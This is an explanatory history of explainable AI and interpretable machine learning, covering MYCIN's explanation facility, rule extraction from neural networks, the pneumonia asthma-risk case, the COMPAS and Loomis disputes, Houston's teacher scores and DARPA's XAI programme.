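# The growth of interest in explainable AI and interpretable machine learning since 2017

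## Black-box models and the earlier attempts to explain AI systems, 1970 to 2012

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) and interpretable machine learning (IML) are two names for research on making the outputs of computer models understandable to people. This research produces either models simple enough to read or separate methods for explaining models that nobody can read. Those who want explanations include programmers looking for errors, doctors deciding whether to follow a program's advice, and people whose loan or job applications go through an automated system.

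In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) date the steep rise of interest in the subject to around 2015, but they trace the field's roots to the regression models of the early nineteenth century and to rule-based machine learning from the 1960s. By the mid-1970s, a medical program at Stanford University could already explain its reasoning when a doctor typed "WHY".

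### Models and explanations

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns inputs, called features, into an output such as a prediction or a decision. During training, an algorithm fits the model to past cases whose outcomes are known. Deployment is the use of the model on real cases, outside research.

Suppose a bank decides on loans by applying a list of three rules in order. It refuses anyone who missed a loan payment in the past year, then refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of monthly income, and approves everyone else. An applicant who has missed no payments earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,350 on debts, which is 45%, so the bank turns her down under the second rule. Anyone with the list can find that reason in seconds and work out that she would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 1,200 or less.

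The bank then replaces the list with an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features (is income above 2,500? has the applicant held the same job for two years?) that ends in an answer. The training algorithm builds each tree from a slightly different sample of the bank's old loans, and the majority answer becomes the decision. For the same applicant, 290 trees might give "refuse" and 210 "approve". If each tree applied ten tests to her, a complete account of the decision would include 5,000 tests. Each test is as easy to read as a line in the old list, but nobody can keep them all in mind, and no single test is the reason for the refusal. The bank accepts this because the ensemble predicts defaults better.

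An ensemble of 500 decision trees is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A short list of rules is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough to read directly. Molnar and colleagues put linear regression, decision trees and decision rules in this group, but note that a regression with hundreds of features, or a very deep tree, stops being readable. A bank would have much the same trouble following 900 rules as 500 trees.

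A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The bank could, for instance, run 10,000 old applications through the ensemble, record its decisions, and fit one small tree, called a surrogate model, to imitate them. The surrogate's quality depends on its fidelity, which one can measure as the share of cases where it gives the same output as the ensemble. At 94% fidelity, six in every hundred applicants would receive a reason for a decision that the bank did not make. Even where the two models agree, the ensemble may have computed its answer differently.

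Explanations also differ in scope. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define a global explanation as one that covers the model and its logic as a whole, and a local explanation as one that covers an individual decision. The bank's small tree is global, since it imitates the ensemble across all applicants. A local explanation would concern only the applicant with the 45% debt burden. It might be a feature attribution, which shows how much each feature contributed to one output. In her case, debt might account for most of the refusal and her short time in her job for a little. It might also be a what-if statement, such as "the ensemble would have approved her with debt payments of 1,100." The choice of scope depends on who is asking, since a regulator checking the bank's policy needs a global explanation, while the applicant has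 little use for one.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model can be opaque because it is too complex for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. The owners of a proprietary model may understand it, while everyone else sees only its inputs and outputs. Sokol and Flach (2021) take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*.

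If the bank keeps its three-rule list secret, the list is a black box to the applicant but not to the loan officer. Fixing this takes no computer science research. The bank can publish the list, a court can order it to, or an inspector can read it in confidence. Disclosure helps much less with the ensemble, because an applicant who received all 500 trees would be no closer to knowing why the bank had refused her. Complexity requires a technical remedy, either a simpler model or a post hoc method. Many commercial models are both secret and complex, so an outsider needs access before applying a technical remedy.

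Sokol and Flach also argue that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on the observer, because people bring different background knowledge to the same model. A statistician can read a regression table that means nothing to most borrowers. The argument is sound for opacity caused by complexity, and it is a problem for any plan to certify a model as "explainable" without stating for whom. It applies less to secrecy, because the observer's skill hardly matters if the owner will not show the model.

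### Expert systems and their traces

The first substantial work on explanation concerned expert systems, programs that use rules supplied by specialists and encoded by programmers, with no training on data. The best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for serious infections. One of its rules was that an organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8, if a laboratory stain is negative and the organism is round. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collected every rule that could reach a conclusion about identity, turned the conditions of those rules into new goals, and asked the physician for any facts it needed.

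The MYCIN team's work on explanation grew out of debugging. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the early program, had added a command that displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the system's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's retrospective, the group then realised at its weekly meetings that showing the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the question on the screen. Translation was manageable because the rules were so uniform. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how programmers had composed every rule from a library of 60 building blocks, each of which had a template with blanks for the particulars.

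Randall Davis, who joined the project later, replaced the single command with WHY and HOW, and added a record of every goal the program had pursued and every rule it had tried. Scott and colleagues print a session in which MYCIN has just prompted the user to say whether an infection began in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program displays the rule that needs the answer, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one still open. A second WHY moves up one level to the goal that the rule serves, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves in the other direction, from an established fact to its source. For one fact, the program displays the rule it used, and for another, it replies that the user supplied the fact in question 11.

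Swartout (1981) identified the great merit of such traces in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, observing that an explanation generated directly from a program's code is bound to be consistent with the code. The bank's surrogate tree, which has 94% fidelity, is not guaranteed to be consistent with the model it approximates.

Doctors appeared to want explanations strongly. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, so on average these physicians did not require a system to be perfect before they would accept it. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the 146 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing. The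 researchers also approached 149 other Stanford physicians, but only 41% replied. The tutorial group expected better things of computers than the others did, but the demands did not differ between subgroups, which makes the ranking harder to dismiss. The survey could not measure whether explanations of the kind MYCIN gave would satisfy anyone.

William Clancey, who helped build MYCIN's explanation facility, tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), he reports his surprise at how little the facility could do for a student. His plainest example is the rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. MYCIN could display the rule but could not give the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The specialist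 who supplied the rule had left the reason out, and the program worked just as well without it.

The trace also did not explain strategy, such as why the program considered one hypothesis before another. MYCIN often tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had typed the rules in. Where the order did have a medical rationale, as when the program established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether the infection was bacterial, the rule's author had not recorded it in the program. Better interviews with the experts would not necessarily have solved this. Clancey found that physicians very often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or took so long to justify it that they were plainly not reciting steps they normally went through.

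Swartout ran into similar problems with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set doses of a heart drug. Digitalis is poisonous in excess and some patients are unusually sensitive to it, so the program lowered the dose when it found a condition that increased sensitivity. Its trace for a patient with an underactive thyroid showed the program adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of those steps were bookkeeping that a physician would do without thinking. The trace included no explicit statement that the program was about to cut the dose, and no reason for the cut.

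In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and voice their questions. Some questions were about its methods, which its explanation routines could handle, and others were about the meaning of its terms. He was most interested in requests for justification. When one user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can raise sensitivity to digitalis. The trials were informal and he did no statistical analysis, so they don't show how common each type of question was, but they do show that users asked for information that no trace could contain.

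The loan example has the same gap, which shows that a model can be entirely readable without including the reasons for its rules. From the three-rule list, the applicant can learn that debts above 40% of income lead to refusal, but not why the limit is 40% rather than 50%.

Swartout and Clancey both tried to restore the missing knowledge. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write the digitalis advisor from a body of facts and principles about the drug, and recorded how it derived each piece of code. When a user asked for a reason, the system looked it up in that record. Clancey wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that an alcoholic patient may draw organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and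 has weaker defences against them.

These explanations were better, but they took more work to produce because people had to write down the justifications as well as the rules. Even the rules were hard to collect. Schwalbe and Finzel say expert systems fell from favour in the 1990s because expert knowledge, much of it implicit, was difficult to capture. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rule base "What Mycin Knows" and taking more than a decade to see that the label was wrong, because the printout contained only the team's representations of what a few doctors knew.

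### Extracting rules from neural networks

Neural networks avoided the labour of writing rules, since a training algorithm sets their internal weights from examples. This also meant that they had no written rules to print as an explanation. A trace of a neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and none of the numbers corresponds to a concept such as "immune system weakened". *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, an early survey by Baron, describes the networks as black boxes whose decisions nobody can explain. Craven (1996), in a doctoral thesis, calls them "notoriously difficult to understand" despite their accuracy. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed the proposed remedies in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* and warned that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never realise their full potential.

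The usual remedy was to extract rules from the finished network. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* proposed a way to derive if-then rules. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a different method that was much closer to later practice. TREPAN feeds inputs to the trained network, treats the network's outputs as the correct answers, and grows a decision tree that reproduces them, so it does not need to interpret the weights. The result is a global surrogate model, the same type that the bank fitted to its ensemble. Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees had high fidelity to the networks they imitated.

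The two researchers also applied TREPAN to a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. *Understanding Time-Series Networks* reports a tree that predicted as accurately as the network, so a user could deploy the readable tree and discard the original. But exchange rates are noisy, and when even a good model can predict little, a simple model may match a complex one that would outperform it on other tasks. One case doesn't show that readable models are generally as accurate as complex ones, and when a surrogate is slightly less accurate than the original, the user still has to choose between accuracy and readability.

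### Feature importance and recommendations in the 2000s

Two modest kinds of explanation spread widely in the following decade. One was the built-in measure of how much each feature mattered in a random forest, the type of tree ensemble that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 and on which the bank's second model is based. Molnar and colleagues count this measure among the milestones of interpretable machine learning.

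One version of the measure works by shuffling the values of one feature. The bank first finds the error rate of its ensemble on a set of old loans, say 12%. It then shuffles only the income column, so that each applicant has somebody else's income. If the error rate rises to 19%, the importance of income is the difference, 7 percentage points. If shuffling the applicants' postcodes leaves the error at 12%, the ensemble got no measurable benefit from postcodes. In symbols, the importance of feature *j* is *e*ⱼ − *e*, where *e* is the original error and *e*ⱼ is the error after shuffling that feature.

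The procedure takes little computation and doesn't require inspecting the trees. But it is global, so it cannot show whether income affected the refused applicant's case. It is also unreliable when features depend on one another. Shuffling incomes creates applicants who earn 1,000 a month and pay 4,000 a month on debts, and the ensemble must extrapolate because the training data contained no such people. Molnar and colleagues warn that this extrapolation can mislead, and that random forests tend to overstate the importance of correlated features.

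The other kind of explanation came from recommender systems, the programs that suggest books, films or products to customers. Online shops of the 2000s attached short reasons to their suggestions, typically that other buyers of an item had also bought this one, or that the customer had liked something similar. These were the first automated explanations many people saw. Each explained a single suggestion in one line, partly to make it more appealing. Sokol and Flach give automated food recommendation as an example of a system that needs a different balance between predictive power and explanation than a car's autopilot does. A bad book recommendation also matters less to a customer than a refused loan does to an applicant. The success of explanations in recommender systems therefore put little pressure on anyone to explain the models behind more serious decisions.

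### The turn to predictive accuracy

Meanwhile, mainstream machine learning was paying less attention to explanation. One reason was the decline of expert systems, on which most of the early work depended. Another was the way the growing field chose its models. As Molnar and colleagues describe the difference, statisticians had traditionally limited a model's complexity in advance, which kept it readable, while machine-learning researchers let the algorithm fit flexible models and chose among them by testing each on data it had not seen. A bank following this procedure might try a rule list, a regression, a neural network and a random forest, and keep whichever makes the fewest errors. An explanation technique tied to one type of model fits badly into this procedure, because the bank does not know beforehand which type it will keep.

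More accurate models also had an advantage because accuracy was easier to measure than understandability. Sokol and Flach point out that researchers can measure, report and compare predictive performance in the same way everywhere. If the ensemble gets 88% of old loans right and the rule list 84%, researchers can compare them on that number, but they had no equivalent number for understanding. Molnar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a known correct explanation against which to check a proposed one. Researchers with a more understandable model therefore had to argue for it without a score that proved the improvement.

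Many engineers also came to believe that a model could not be both accurate and explainable, which Sokol and Flach consider a mistake. Engineers who believed this, and whose employers profited from accuracy, had little reason to look for a model that was both. In 2012 a deep neural network, a model with many layers of computation, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Much of the field then moved to deep neural networks, which were about as hard to interpret as any models in use and very unlike a readable list of rules.

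The evidence for this decline comes mostly from researchers' retrospective accounts rather than counts of papers, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Research certainly did not stop completely. Molnar and colleagues call interpretability "underexplored" in these years but note that regression analysis and rule-based learning stayed active throughout, and the abbreviation "XAI" dates from a 2004 paper.

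Sokol and Flach describe the later surge as "more of a renaissance" than the birth of a field, and the methods support this description. LIME, a well-known technique from 2016, fits a simple surrogate model to a black box's inputs and outputs, as TREPAN had done twenty years earlier. Unlike TREPAN, it does so only in the neighbourhood of a single case. Some earlier researchers also returned to the subject. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN four decades earlier, writes on his page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that between 2017 and 2021 he belonged to the group that presented psychological models of explanation to the AI researchers in a United States defence programme on explainable AI.

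## Opaque models enter medicine, courts and schools, 2012 to 2018

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a deep neural network. Contestants' programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error when the right category was not among its five best guesses. The Toronto network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. That gap was far larger than the previous year's progress, and computer-vision researchers soon switched to deep networks.

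The network had about 60 million weights, which the training algorithm set from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Graphics processors, chips built for video games, made the arithmetic practical. Companies with enough examples could use the same approach for speech or medical scans, and where examples were scarce they could reuse parts of a trained network. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes work in which researchers fed the output of an internal layer of an ImageNet network to a simple classifier. Without the training of a new deep network, the classifier beat the best existing systems at several other tasks, including telling bird species apart.

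According to Gilpin and colleagues, ResNet, a popular later network, uses about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one image, compared with the 5,000 tests in the bank's ensemble. Yet the disputes over patients, defendants and teachers that drew wider attention to explanation in these years concerned older and mostly simpler models.

### Business adoption to 2019

Surveys suggest that AI spread quickly through large companies, but the questions changed from year to year. In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey asked about 3,000 executives who already knew something about AI whether their companies used any AI technology at scale or in a core part of the business. One in five said yes. In 2018 it asked whether the company had embedded at least one AI capability in its business processes, and 47% said yes. A chatbot in one department could count under the second wording but not the first,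 so part of the apparent increase comes from the change in wording. In 2019 McKinsey asked about AI in a process or product in at least one function or business unit, and 58% said yes.

McKinsey also defined AI broadly. Its 2018 list included robotic process automation, which automates office routines using rules written by people and was among the most widely adopted items. A company could therefore count as an adopter without using any opaque models. The US Census Bureau surveyed firms of all sizes about their activity in 2017 and found that fewer than 6% used any AI technology, although those firms employed about 18% of workers.

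Researchers often cited market figures to show how important explanation had become. *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019) uses two forecasts to support its claim that machine learning was everywhere. One predicted that worldwide AI investment would rise from $24 billion in 2018 to $77.7 billion in 2022, and the other that revenue from AI software would rise from $8.1 billion in 2018 to $105.8 billion in 2025. Sales forecasts are weaker evidence of use than a survey, and these don't separate opaque models from interpretable ones, or decisions about people from decisions about stock and machinery. They make a growing demand for explanation plausible, but the individual cases are better evidence of what people wanted explained.

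### The asthma rule

The medical case began in the 1990s, when a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and reanalyzed its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

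Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional statistical method that gives each feature a weight.

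A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the project, the team showed the rule to its doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but said after some thought that the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

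A hypothetical example shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 asthmatics come to hospital with pneumonia, and that 200 of them would die if treated at home. The staff send them all to intensive care, where 50 die. Their recorded death rate is therefore 5%, well below the roughly 11% for all patients in the data. A model trained on these records predicts 5%, which is correct as long as asthmatics keep getting intensive care. If the hospital uses the prediction to send them home, they lose the treatment that kept the rate low, and it rises to 20%.

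Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, since those patients had received the same care. The model would score better because it had learned the pattern. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, observes that such a model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to predict how patients will fare under their usual care, while a doctor has to decide what that care should be.

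The researchers had not seen the asthma rule inside the neural network, but they inferred that it must have learned the rule too, because it had trained on the same data. They knew how to fix that fault, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about faults they had not found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk, and nobody would have known to look for the error. So the team decided not to use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

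This case is unusual because the model's own developers were the ones asking for an explanation. When they could not get one, they chose a different model, and no patient was harmed.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues tried to show that doctors need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

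log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, xⱼ is the value of one feature, and fⱼ is a curve that gives the feature's contribution at each value. The total is in log-odds, which are then converted to a probability. A total of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one full point, which would raise that total to at least −1.2 and the risk to at least 23%. A doctor can inspect each curve as a graph and each pair of features as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 features and 10 pairs, so showing the whole model took 56 pictures.

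The model scored 0.857, slightly above a random forest at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the user could remove it by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it by hand. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, two similar patterns that the 1990s team had missed. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment was the reason in both cases. Another graph looked odd because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Rates in that range had apparently been coded as zero, for "normal".

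The result is weaker evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability than it may seem. The 2015 comparison used the set of patients on which the old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02, so there was little accuracy to lose. Caruana and colleagues did not use the set with the gap of 0.09, which would have been a harder test. Their second experiment, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, was much larger and had a similar result. The additive model scored 0.7833 and boosted trees, another opaque ensemble, scored 0.7835. But the additive model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers took one patient at a time and sorted the terms by their contribution to that patient's prediction. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning, the largest contribution came from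 40 previous inpatient stays.

Readability also helped only because doctors already knew asthma was dangerous. If a false pattern had agreed with medical opinion, they could have read it and still left it in the model.

### COMPAS in Broward County

In the courts, people who had not built the model wanted it explained. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scored defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, using their criminal records and an interview. The scores informed bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, and judges in Wisconsin saw them at sentencing. In a 2013 Wisconsin case, the prosecutor and defence lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge looked at Zilly's scores, said they were about as bad as they could be, and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

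Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported the Zilly case in *Machine Bias*, published by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica. They also obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again, and for violent crime the figure was 20%.

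The errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black people as higher risk, against 23.5% of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of white people as lower risk, against 28.0% of black people. None of the questions was about race, but the answers to some, such as whether a parent had been in prison, could correlate with it.

Northpointe rejected the analysis. It argued in part that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend at similar rates. ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's defence can both be right. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 500 reoffend in the first and 300 in the second. A score flags 600 people in the first group, of whom 360 reoffend, and 300 in the second, of whom 180 reoffend. A flag is correct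 60% of the time in each group. But the score wrongly flags 240 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 48%, and only 120 of the 700 in the second, or 17%.

The two sides also argued over statistical technique. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including, in one test, people whom the journalists could not follow for a full two years. The whole dispute concerned only scores and later arrests, so outsiders could take part without seeing inside COMPAS. Publishing the formula would not have settled which kind of error matters more.

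Only the formula, however, could show what produced the disparity. On the day before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica what Angwin and colleagues call the basics, including that education and employment were among the factors. It withheld the calculations, which it said were proprietary. The secrecy left even simple facts uncertain, such as how many inputs the score used. ProPublica had written that the scores came from 137 questions, and a 2018 article in the journal *Science Advances* treated all 137 as inputs. The company, by then trading as equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 were about a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and were not used in the risk score.

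### State v. Loomis

Seven weeks after the ProPublica article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a defendant had a right to know more about how COMPAS had scored him. The state believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years of confinement.

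Loomis argued that the court had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Wisconsin defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the score's accuracy because its calculation was a trade secret. He also argued that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Justice Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis could at least check what went into the score. His report listed 21 questions with answers, such as 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He had also seen the same report as the judge, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be mistaken. This reasoning covers errors in the inputs but not in the formula, since Loomis could not learn how much the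 12 arrests had counted against him.

The weakness is clearest in the court's treatment of sex. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being male as a cause of crime. The state said that COMPAS only compared each person with others of the same sex. Bradley acknowledged that the two sides disagreed because the method was secret, then concluded that using gender made COMPAS more accurate, even though the court did not know how COMPAS used it.

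Bradley barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and from treating a score as decisive in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Every report containing a score must also carry written cautions, including that the company will not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores identify groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparity, and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

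Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it over her dissent.

Loomis got no explanation and no new sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, which made it hard for Loomis to show harm. Later defendants got the cautions, which give judges reasons to doubt the score, but judges cannot know how much to doubt it without the weights.

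### The Houston teachers

Houston's public schools licensed a system for scoring teachers in 2011 from the SAS Institute, a North Carolina software company. Courthouse News describes it as a proprietary algorithm that compared the test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. This approach, known as value-added measurement, aims to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' progress. A teacher scores well if the class does better than its earlier results predict. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, and that the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations.

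The Houston Federation of Teachers and a few of its members sued in 2014. They could see their scores but not the data or the program behind them. *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017), an education blogger's account of the case, repeats a complaint that SAS had not allowed the district to see or test the method either. If so, the district was dismissing teachers based on scores it could not check.

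In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Magistrate Judge Smith (2017) saw nothing wrong in principle with an employer measuring performance by numbers. But a company's understandable wish to keep its algorithm secret conflicted with a public employee's right to due process. Teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, according to a passage from the decision reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). Smith thought the remedy was to overturn the policy rather than publish the algorithm.

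The decision was a summary-judgment opinion, a ruling on which claims could proceed to trial, though some supporters described it as the end of value-added scoring in Houston. The two sides settled that October. The teachers' union AFT announced that the district had agreed not to dismiss anyone over a value-added score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

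The teachers won more than Loomis did, although both had argued that basing decisions on trade-secret scores violated due process. One likely reason is that Houston had counted the scores heavily in evaluations that could end a career, while Loomis's judge said that his score had not affected the sentence. The teachers gained protection from dismissal based on secret scores, but SAS still did not reveal to them how it calculated the scores.

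### Secrecy and complexity in the four cases

The pneumonia researchers could inspect every weight in their neural network, but the network was too complex to understand. For Loomis, the Broward County defendants and the Houston teachers, the main obstacle was that the models were kept secret.

The complexity of COMPAS and the Houston method is less certain because both were secret. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model with only four features (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. This suggests that courts could have used a readable model with little loss of accuracy, though it does not prove that COMPAS was simple, since a complicated formula may perform no better than a simple one. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), part of a later exchange with two Northpointe employees, also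 treats COMPAS as an example of the problems with proprietary models. The Houston method was probably harder to understand. The union called it incomprehensible as well as secret, and most teachers would have needed a statistician even with the full equations. Statisticians were available, but they had no access to the data and program.

Explanation methods for neural networks would not have helped much in either dispute. Many of them work by changing an input slightly, rerunning the model and recording how the output changes, but Loomis could not run COMPAS. He could have asked an expert to fit a surrogate model to other defendants' recorded scores, but the expert would have had to guess the inputs, and Northpointe could have objected that the surrogate was not its model.

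Computer scientists nevertheless used these cases to justify research on explaining complex models. Gilpin and colleagues open their 2018 survey with COMPAS, then describe how easily small changes to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. They cite both as reasons to make automated decisions explainable. Most of the survey covers methods for deep networks. Their argument would apply if courts used such networks, but publishing the formula would have helped the defendants of 2016 more directly.

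### From cases to general demands

Official bodies soon drew general principles from these disputes. In October 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which cited ProPublica's investigation as an example of possible bias. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the office wanted AI systems to be open, transparent and understandable so that people could question the assumptions behind a decision. In January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, listed seven principles for algorithms. One was explanation, which the council considered particularly important in public policy.

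In April 2017 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, named interpretability as one of the main areas for new research in machine learning, and argued that supporting this work would help to keep public confidence. Later that year the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, made a more drastic proposal. Its first recommendation was that public agencies in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education should stop using black-box systems. At a minimum, it wanted such systems open to public testing and review. The recommendation to stop applied to systems that were secret as well as those that were too complex to understand, and an agency could meet it by using a simpler model or none.

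National strategies followed in 2018, the year in which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. France's strategy included proposals for algorithmic transparency, audits and research on more explainable models. A draft manifesto by Dutch AI researchers focused on explainable AI. The European Commission said in April that developers should build AI systems so that humans can understand the basis of the systems' actions, and called for research to support this. Carvalho and colleagues offer such documents as evidence of public awareness. The documents show that governments had taken up the subject, but most of them had no legal force, and governments gave up little by committing to explainability.

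In August 2017 the New York City council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of the automated systems they used to impose penalties or allocate services, and to let members of the public test the systems with their own data. The council passed a much weaker version, which became law in January 2018. The law set up a task force to recommend, among other things, how a person affected by an automated decision could request an explanation. The task force reported in November 2019, after some of its members had complained that the city would not tell them which systems its agencies were using.

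## The United States defence programme on explainable AI, 2015 to 2021

The United States Department of Defense wanted explanations from machine-learning systems because its staff would have to decide when to rely on them. Its research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), formulated the Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015. DARPA called for proposals in August 2016, started the work in May 2017 and ended it in 2021. Some accounts, including TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), date the launch to 2016, the year of the call.

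### The analyst and the operator

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), focuses on two kinds of user. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large collections of video, text and other data and recommends items for attention. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software can get worse as the data change. The analyst has to decide which items to investigate and which to report as evidence. The other is an operator who sends an autonomous system, such as a drone, on missions. Conditions often differ from those the designers planned for, so the operator has to judge which missions the system can handle.

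Suppose the analyst's software flags 100 video clips as showing trucks loading cargo, and 70 of the flags are correct. She passes on 30 false alarms if she accepts every flag, and loses 70 good leads if she ignores them all. Knowing that the software is right 70% of the time doesn't help her judge any particular clip. DARPA wanted users to have "appropriate" trust, which here means relying on the 70 correct flags and doubting the other 30. An explanation that made her more confident about all 100 would be worse than no explanation, because she would be more likely to accept the false alarms.

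In DARPA's plan, an autonomous system would explain its behaviour in a review after a mission, and its operator would use the review to decide which tasks to give it next. The explanation therefore had to help the operator predict what the system would do in situations it had not yet encountered.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), written for prospective applicants, describes the intended user as an expert in the subject matter but not in AI. An analyst, for example, would know what a loading operation looks like but not how a neural network works. This ruled out explanations that only a programmer could read, such as the rules that a command in MYCIN printed in LISP.

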